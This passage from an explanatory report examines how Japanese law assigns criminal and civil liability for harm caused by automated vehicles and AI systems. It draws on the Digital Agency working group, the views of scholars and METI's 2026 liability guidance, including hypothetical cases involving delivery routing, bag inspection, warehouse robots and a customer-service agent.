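Another member, Goto (後藤), observed that people at Mitsubishi could not have foreseen who would be hit, but could have foreseen a serious accident sooner or later if they did nothing. Developers who receive repeated reports of the same strange behaviour are in a similar position, even if they cannot explain it. Goto thought that an error nobody had noticed would not normally amount to negligence at the first accident, provided that the company met the safety standards and had proper checks. Failing to send out a correction in time after that accident could amount to negligence.

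### The black box

Yuki Yamashita (山下, 2019) reached a similar conclusion before the working group existed. *AI・ロボットによる事故の責任の所在について* sets out the dilemma in terms of the existing case law. A manufacturer can hardly predict what a learning system will do, which suggests that the manufacturer is never negligent. But if the manufacturer only has to foresee the basic part of the causal sequence, and that part may itself be a black box, foreseeability is almost impossible to deny.

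Yamashita proposes limiting the manufacturer's duty. A manufacturer that meets the legal standards should not be guilty merely for selling the product if preventing the harm would have cost far more than its competitors spend. It must still collect and publish information about dangers, warn users, supply updates and, if the danger becomes clear, recall the product. Suppose a level 3 car asks its driver to take over too late for any human to respond. The manufacturer has to correct the system or recall the car, and is negligent if it does neither. If it has met all of these duties, nobody is criminally liable for the accident.

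Some scholars would go further and treat the remaining danger of useful AI as a permitted risk, one that society accepts in return for the benefits. Yamashita rejected this approach for now, arguing that it makes non-users bear the harm while few people use the technology, and that weighing benefits against risks tends to assume the conclusion. Yamashita accepted that the answer could change once automated cars are familiar to everyone. Japan has since legalised level 4 automated driving services, but that does not mean everyone is familiar with them. Hihara's thesis discusses permitted risk separately from the maker's negligence. It analyses that negligence largely as a failure to act, and examines what creates a duty to act and how that duty relates to product recalls.

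Koki Nezu doubts that better rules on negligence can solve the whole problem. Nezu's doctoral thesis, *AI の刑事責任*, divides the black box problem into two difficulties. The first is that people cannot predict exactly what the system will do. Negligence law can cope with this, since developers need not foresee the mechanism. The second is that people may be unable to establish afterwards why the system acted as it did. Nezu compares this to a case in which two workers carelessly throw tiles off a roof, one tile injures a passer-by, and nobody can tell who threw it. A more refined test of foreseeability does not help to decide which worker to hold responsible.

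Nezu proposes treating the AI itself as a responsible actor, as a legal fiction. The AI would then be held responsible for the harm, and its human makers and users would normally escape punishment. In a 2021 article, Nezu calls this a breakwater and argues for it on the ground that the law could otherwise punish the most careful developers. Developers who study more risks become aware of more risks, which may make them easier to convict when one of those risks materialises.

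That is a serious objection to any test based on foreseeability alone, but Imai's test largely answers it, because listing a risk and dealing with it counts in the developer's favour. The fiction seems to add little. Nezu would still punish developers for plainly defective sensors or sloppy programming, so the fiction would mainly protect developers whom a court should acquit anyway because prosecutors could not prove a breach. Yamashita makes a related criticism of giving AI legal personality, that it hides a decision to make victims bear the loss.

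### Writing foreseeable accidents into safety standards

The working group proposes settling more of these questions before an accident happens. The safety standards require an automated driving system not to endanger other traffic, and the transport ministry's guidelines require that it cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" accident resulting in injury. Manufacturers told the group they did not know what would satisfy either requirement. The group wants officials to work out, for each type of accident, when the harm is concretely foreseeable and what counts as a breach of the duty to avoid it. The answers would go into the standards, first in words and later, where possible, in numbers.

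Officials would build on four principles. An automated vehicle should:

- obey the Road Traffic Act;
- cause no accident as long as everyone else obeys it;
- avoid accidents as far as possible when others do not;
- limit the damage when an accident is unavoidable.

The third principle is the hardest to turn into a number. When a car turns right in Japan, it crosses the path of oncoming traffic, and under the principle of trust the driver may not assume that everyone keeps to the speed limit. In past rulings, courts expected turning drivers to allow for oncoming cars travelling 10 to 40 km/h over the limit, depending on the facts. Judges can choose the figure after the accident, but a programmer needs one in advance. Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and the turn takes four seconds. An oncoming car covers about 78 metres in that time at 70 km/h and about 111 metres at 100 km/h. A vehicle programmed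 to allow for 70 km/h might make a turn that a court later calls negligent, while one programmed for 100 km/h might wait a long time in heavy traffic. One member of the group suggested a uniform rule, but another worried that human drivers would struggle to follow a strict one.

A developer whose vehicle performed as the standards require would have a strong defence. The group expects that such a developer could, in principle, have neither foreseen nor avoided the accident, and that prosecutors would take compliance into account. But the group did not propose immunity. A court may still find that the harm was foreseeable and avoidable if technology or industry practice has moved ahead of the standards. The negligence might then lie in the manufacturer's failure to improve the system voluntarily, or in the transport ministry's failure to update the standards.

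This makes the law more predictable for accidents that people already understand. For new behaviour, much depends on how quickly companies and officials learn from the first incident. The group therefore wants companies to share data on near misses as well as accidents. It also recognises that an update can take time to write and test, and that some vehicles will need new hardware, so Imai's exception for an "easy" change will not cover every delay. The group suggested that manufacturers might stop owners from ignoring updates by forcing the installation or disabling automated driving until the owner accepts them.

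### Blame, fear and finding the cause

Harada (原田), an administrative lawyer in the group, questioned whether searching for a guilty individual makes sense for fully automated driving. Many people contribute to such a system, and courts may struggle to identify whose act caused an accident. The person who happens to be most closely connected with the accident could take all the blame, and fear of this could discourage others from developing the technology. Harada suggested that manufacturers, users and the state share the cost of compensation instead, but admitted that this scheme was unlikely to be adopted. Inatani (稲谷), another member, warned that heavier penalties can also lead companies to hide evidence.

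Two months earlier, Takahashi had told the third meeting that prosecutions over technical judgments are very rare. Most of the medical cases involved crude mistakes, such as giving a patient disinfectant through a drip. This is somewhat reassuring, but Takahashi also described a case in which prosecutors charged a doctor over the death of a child injured by a chopstick. In Takahashi's view, the autopsy had already ruled out the prosecutors' theory. A developer might reasonably fear that prosecutors would make the same mistake with AI, which they understand less well than medicine.

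Matsunaga (松永), whose wife and daughter died in 2019 when an elderly driver pressed the wrong pedal, spoke for an association of bereaved families at the fifth meeting. The association strongly supports automated driving because it could save lives. It accepts that developers should not be punished if the vehicle obeyed the traffic rules and an accident still happened. But it thinks the public would neither accept nor trust the technology if developers could ignore those rules without any risk of punishment. Takahashi opposed immunity for the same reason, and also argued that it would deprive victims of their right to take part in a criminal trial.

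Better accident investigation would help both sides and reduce the problem of unexplained causes that Nezu describes. When the group reported, a committee at a traffic accident research institute had investigated one automated vehicle accident. The committee could not compel anyone to cooperate, and was unable to interview some of the people involved, including victims. The group recommended requiring manufacturers to cooperate and, in the longer term, creating an independent body similar to the Japan Transport Safety Board. This body would investigate causes separately from any attempt to assign blame. Takahashi thinks courts should respect its findings on what happened, but decide for themselves whether anyone was negligent. The separation would not be complete, because prosecutors could still obtain the investigators' material through a compulsory search.

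The plan presented at the group's sixth meeting gave most of this work to the transport ministry. Conclusions were due in fiscal 2025 on making the safety standards more specific, getting manufacturers to cooperate with investigations, and requiring systems already in use to meet updated standards. Proposals for an independent investigation body were due by the end of 2025. A legal requirement to update existing systems could matter most in a criminal case, because it would give prosecutors a specific omission to point to. Without one, Imai and Yamashita have to derive a duty to correct a dangerous system from general principles.

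## Who must pay when an AI system causes harm?

For most AI now in use, a business that carelessly relied on the system's output has to pay for the resulting harm. The developer usually pays only if it failed to explain the system's limits or to guard against a danger that users could not easily see. If the AI is part of a physical product, the manufacturer may also have to pay for harm caused by a defect, even if it was not negligent. In road accidents, the vehicle's owner or other operator normally pays first.

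*Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives the fullest account of how these rules apply to AI. It interprets existing law and does not bind the courts. A study group of legal and technical experts analysed hypothetical cases because courts had decided very few real ones. METI had heard that uncertainty about liability made companies hesitate to develop or adopt AI. The guidance deals mainly with harm to third parties, who often have no contract with the companies involved and so must sue under Article 709 of the Civil Code or the Product Liability Act.

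Article 709 is hard to apply when an AI system acts on its own, because there may be no human decision for a court to judge. METI therefore divides AI into two categories by how people use it. Assistive AI supports a human who makes the final judgment, and most current AI seems to be assistive. Substitutive AI replaces some or all of that judgment, and its supplier intends people to rely on it.

### Assistive AI

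A business that uses assistive AI owes the same care as it would if it made the decision without the AI. It cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that the system recommended it. In principle, using the system does not raise the standard of care either, although the study group heard a suggestion that very accurate systems might affect what care requires.

The developer is rarely liable to the victim, because courts usually treat the user's decision as the direct cause of the harm. The developer's main duty is to explain what the system can and cannot do, how to use it and what the important risks are.

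In METI's first example, a trucking company uses an AI system to plan its deliveries. Drivers normally follow the suggested routes, but the company has trained them to check the road and go another way if it is unsafe. One day the system picks a road too narrow for a large truck. The driver hesitates but goes ahead because the schedule is tight and late deliveries carry penalties. The truck runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods.

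The driver is probably negligent, since drivers can easily see that a road is too narrow and can usually turn back. If so, the haulage company has to pay as the driver's employer, under Article 715 of the Civil Code. Managers might be negligent too if they had ordered drivers always to follow the AI. The developer probably owes the customer nothing, because it had explained that drivers must check the road. The answer would be different if the developer knew the system had a strong tendency to choose dangerous roads.

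METI supports this with a 2018 ruling by the Fukushima District Court. A motorist followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car, and sued the system's manufacturers. The court held that the directions were not the legal cause of the damage. It reasoned that a navigation system cannot reflect the current condition of every road, that the driver was best placed to judge it, and that the manufacturers had warned drivers to do so on the screen and in the manual. The official map also showed the road as one for light vehicles, so the system had not included a road that no vehicle could use.

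This reasoning is convincing when a driver can see the danger through the windscreen, but less so when nobody could tell from a single output that something is wrong. In another of METI's examples, a property company screens applicants with an AI system that is biased against women. Nobody could detect the bias from one rejection, so the developer has a duty to reduce it or warn the company, and is probably liable if it did neither. The company may also be liable, because one of its employees vaguely sensed that rejections of women had risen unnaturally, and asking the developer a few basic questions might have exposed the problem.

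If the bias appears only later because society has changed, neither company was negligent when the system was introduced. Each may become negligent once it can recognise the bias, which the developer could do earlier because it has more expertise. A developer that never monitored the system could also be negligent.

### Substitutive AI

For substitutive AI, METI draws on two Supreme Court rulings on cash machines, which pay out money without any bank employee making a decision. In the 1993 case, someone used a genuine card and the correct PIN to withdraw money without authority. The bank's terms excluded its liability, and the court held that these terms were valid unless there were special circumstances, such as the bank managing PINs poorly. A thief could extract the coded PIN from the card's magnetic strip with the help of a commercially available reader. But this took some computing skill,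 and the court did not consider the card insecure enough to invalidate the terms.

In 2003 the court held that a bank is not negligent only if it took care over the whole system, including its installation and management, to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. This included telling customers that they could withdraw money by machine. No employee had handled the withdrawal, so the court judged how the bank had set up and run the system.

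The comparison with AI is imperfect. The rulings concern Article 478 of the Civil Code, which covers payments to the wrong person, rather than Article 709. The bank's customers had also agreed to its terms and risked losing money, whereas a person hit by a robot may have agreed to nothing and could be seriously injured. METI partly allows for this by requiring a higher level of safety where people might be injured.

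An AI system has to pass two tests to count as substitutive:

- **Necessity:** leaving the judgment to the AI must bring benefits that would be hard to achieve with a human involved, such as handling more work than people could manage.
- **Accuracy and safety:** the AI must do the work at least as well as a reasonable person, or control the risk of harm adequately by comparison. Human review of difficult cases can help the process as a whole to reach this standard.

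The standard may rise as better systems become common. If a system passes both tests, its user has a duty to build a sound process around the AI, with human involvement where necessary, and to run that process carefully, for example by checking that accuracy has not fallen. The user no longer has a duty to check and correct every output. The developer must meet a higher standard than for assistive AI because the system's mistakes may cause harm directly.

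In one of METI's examples, a company uses AI and X-rays to inspect bags for metal. The AI finds about 98% of metal objects of at least 1 mm under specific conditions, and sends uncertain images to human reviewers. The combined process is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious miss, the AI misses a 2 cm cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer. If the inspection company built and ran the process properly, it was not negligent. The customer can still claim from the bag's manufacturer under the Product Liability Act.

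A weakness of this approach is that a business may not know which category its AI belongs to until a court decides. A company might stop checking outputs because it believes the system is substitutive, then learn after an accident that the system was not accurate enough. The court would then blame the company for not checking. METI suggests testing the system in its working environment against the standard traditionally required for the task. The results would give the company evidence for its decision, but a court could still disagree.

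### When a robot injures a worker

Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer must pay for injury or property damage caused by a defect in its product, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should normally have. The defect may be in the product's design, manufacture, warnings or instructions.

METI applies the Act to a case in which a 300 kg warehouse robot hits an employee. The robot carries goods at up to 1.2 metres per second (about walking pace). Its navigation can count as substitutive if the warehouse company assesses the risks and restricts where and how the robot operates.

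It is hard to say how safe such a robot should be. A court could compare accident rates before and after the robot was introduced, but there is little data yet. It could also ask whether a human forklift driver would have avoided the accident, although a forklift is a different machine. METI treats both comparisons as useful evidence, but its main test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident.

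Suppose a software bug makes the robot underestimate its stopping distance, so it brakes too late to avoid hitting a worker who walks into its path. The design is probably defective, so the manufacturer pays. The warehouse company could hardly have prepared for a hidden fault in a basic safety function. But if the company let dirt build up on the sensors after the manufacturer told it to clean them, the company is probably liable. The manufacturer should still have provided some safeguard against this foreseeable neglect, such as an alert when the sensors become less sensitive.

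In a harder case, a worker is carrying a stepladder sideways on one shoulder. The robot's image recognition system should detect people early and slow the robot down, but it does not recognise the worker's unusual outline. The worker suddenly steps in front of the robot, and its separate protective stop works but cannot prevent the collision.

METI thinks a design defect is unlikely here, because image recognition is hard to make reliable in exceptional situations, and the manufacturer had explained the risk and provided the protective stop as a backup. The warehouse company may be liable for failing to stop the robots while staff dealt with a problem on the floor. If the warehouse company had taken reasonable precautions, the worker might get no damages from either company, though workers' accident insurance would cover some losses, such as medical expenses.

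The law is less clear if the manufacturer introduces the bug in a later update, because courts judge whether a product was defective at the time of delivery. Some of the study group thought a faulty update counts as a defect only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. Others thought it counts whenever the parties expected the manufacturer to keep updating the product. In either case, the injured worker could sue under Article 709 but would have to prove negligence.

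The Act also has a defence for defects that nobody could have recognised with the scientific and technical knowledge available at delivery. No Japanese court has accepted this defence so far, but METI thinks one might in a case involving AI. If courts applied it broadly, victims would bear the cost of harm caused by the AI behaviour that is hardest to predict.

### AI agents

METI says less about AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps to reach a goal, because methods of assessing their risks are still developing. In its example, a company that sells online courses uses an agent to answer customers' questions. The company's records show that a course does not qualify for a public subsidy, but the agent relies on information from the internet and tells a customer that the course does. The customer then enrols.

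If the agent is substitutive, the company's liability depends on whether it built a process that could answer such an important question accurately, perhaps by passing it to a human. Its liability may also depend on whether it used earlier mistakes to improve the system and told customers that the answers came from an AI and might be wrong. If the agent is assistive, an employee may be negligent for relying on the wrong answer, or the company may be negligent for assigning too few people to check the answers. The developer's liability depends on how well it designed the agent to handle outside information and tools, and on what it told the company about the risks.

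Lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) warn in *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"* that some systems may not fit neatly into either category. They also note that the guidance does not cover open-source AI, which many businesses use.

### Does following the government's guidelines help?

Under the government's AI Guidelines for Business, revised in March 2026, companies should identify the risks of their AI, manage them and keep reviewing the results. The guidelines are voluntary, and whether a company followed them does not by itself determine whether it was negligent.

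But following the guidelines can help a company defend itself on both parts of negligence. If it investigated the risks properly and an unusual risk still emerged, a court is more likely to find that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it took reasonable measures against the risks it expected, a court is less likely to find that it breached its duty to avoid the result. For the bag inspection company, METI lists measures such as using experienced reviewers, keeping images and logs, and telling the developer about serious misses.

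This partly answers Nezu's concern that developers who study more risks become easier to blame. But a company that identifies a danger and does nothing about it will be in a worse position, because its own records may prove that it foresaw the harm.

### Software and the problem of proof

The Product Liability Act covers only movable goods, so it does not apply to software on its own. Someone harmed by a chatbot or a screening program has to prove negligence. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which came into effect in December 2024, now covers software. In Japan, the Digital Agency's *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a plan prepared for its working group on automated vehicles, assigned a general study of product liability to the Consumer Affairs Agency and others.

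The gap matters less for robots, because software built into a product counts as part of it. METI thinks this can include software that runs on a remote server. In its example, a robot's battery overheats, and a diagnostic AI supplied with the robot misclassifies the alarm as a sensor fault and advises a worker to disable a safeguard. The battery then catches fire. Even if the manufacturer had warned that the AI's advice might be wrong, the robot may be defective because an ordinary worker could disable the safeguard.

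Victims also have to prove their case with evidence that the companies hold. A court can order a company to produce documents, and if the company refuses, the court may accept what the victim says they contain. If the company objects that the documents contain trade secrets, the court weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence.

Courts can also presume negligence in some circumstances. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors are presumed negligent if they ignore a drug's instructions without good reason and an accident results. In 1957 it found a doctor negligent over an infected injection without deciding whether the cause was a bad solution or poor disinfection. METI says such presumptions are exceptional and cannot simply be transferred to AI, but that courts might consider them where, for example, life or health is at stake. The 1957 approach could help injured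 people when nobody can explain exactly how an AI system failed, as long as every plausible explanation involves carelessness by the same company.

In product defect cases, some courts have required the victim to show only that the product behaved abnormally during normal use. This works for a robot that suddenly makes a dangerous movement for no reason, but less well for one whose behaviour varies so much that it is hard to say what is abnormal.

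Causation can be hard to prove even when negligence is clear. METI gives the example of a company that used an inspection AI with 70% accuracy when it should have used one with 90%. Out of 100 dangerous objects, the weaker system misses 30 and the better one would have missed 10. If the better system would have caught everything the weaker one did, it would also have caught 20 of the 30 objects that the weaker one missed. The chance that it would have prevented a particular victim's injury is then about two-thirds, which may not meet the "high degree of probability" that civil courts require.

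In some lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability that the plaintiff had the disease. That method would compensate this victim for about two-thirds of the loss, but METI thinks it could be used only to a limited extent in AI cases.

### Injuries on the road

People injured by vehicles can usually avoid these problems. Under the automobile compensation act of 1955, the vehicle's owner or other operator must pay unless they prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. Compulsory insurance pays up to 30 million yen for a death, and most motorists also have unlimited voluntary cover. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective. The act does not cover property damage.

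Goto set out three options for vehicles at level 4 and above in the Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第4回)議事録* (2024):

- end the operator's near-strict liability and make the manufacturer pay unless it proves there was no defect;
- exempt both if the vehicle meets set standards, and pay victims from a fund financed by manufacturers;
- keep the present system and make it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers.

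Making manufacturers pay would give them the strongest incentive to improve safety, but disputes over defects could delay compensation. A compensation fund would probably cap payments. Keeping the present system, which holds operators liable, protects victims best, and a transport ministry panel provisionally chose it in 2018. Takahashi objected that operators might resent being sued over driving they do not control. But the operator of a robotaxi would normally be the company running the service.

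The Digital Agency left the issue for the transport ministry to consider from July 2025, and it is unclear whether the ministry has settled it. The ministry plans to submit a bill in January 2027 that would extend recall duties to developers of automated driving systems, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by IT Home (IT之家) on 1 December 2026. These duties would make developers responsible for correcting faults, which is separate from compensating people already hurt by them.
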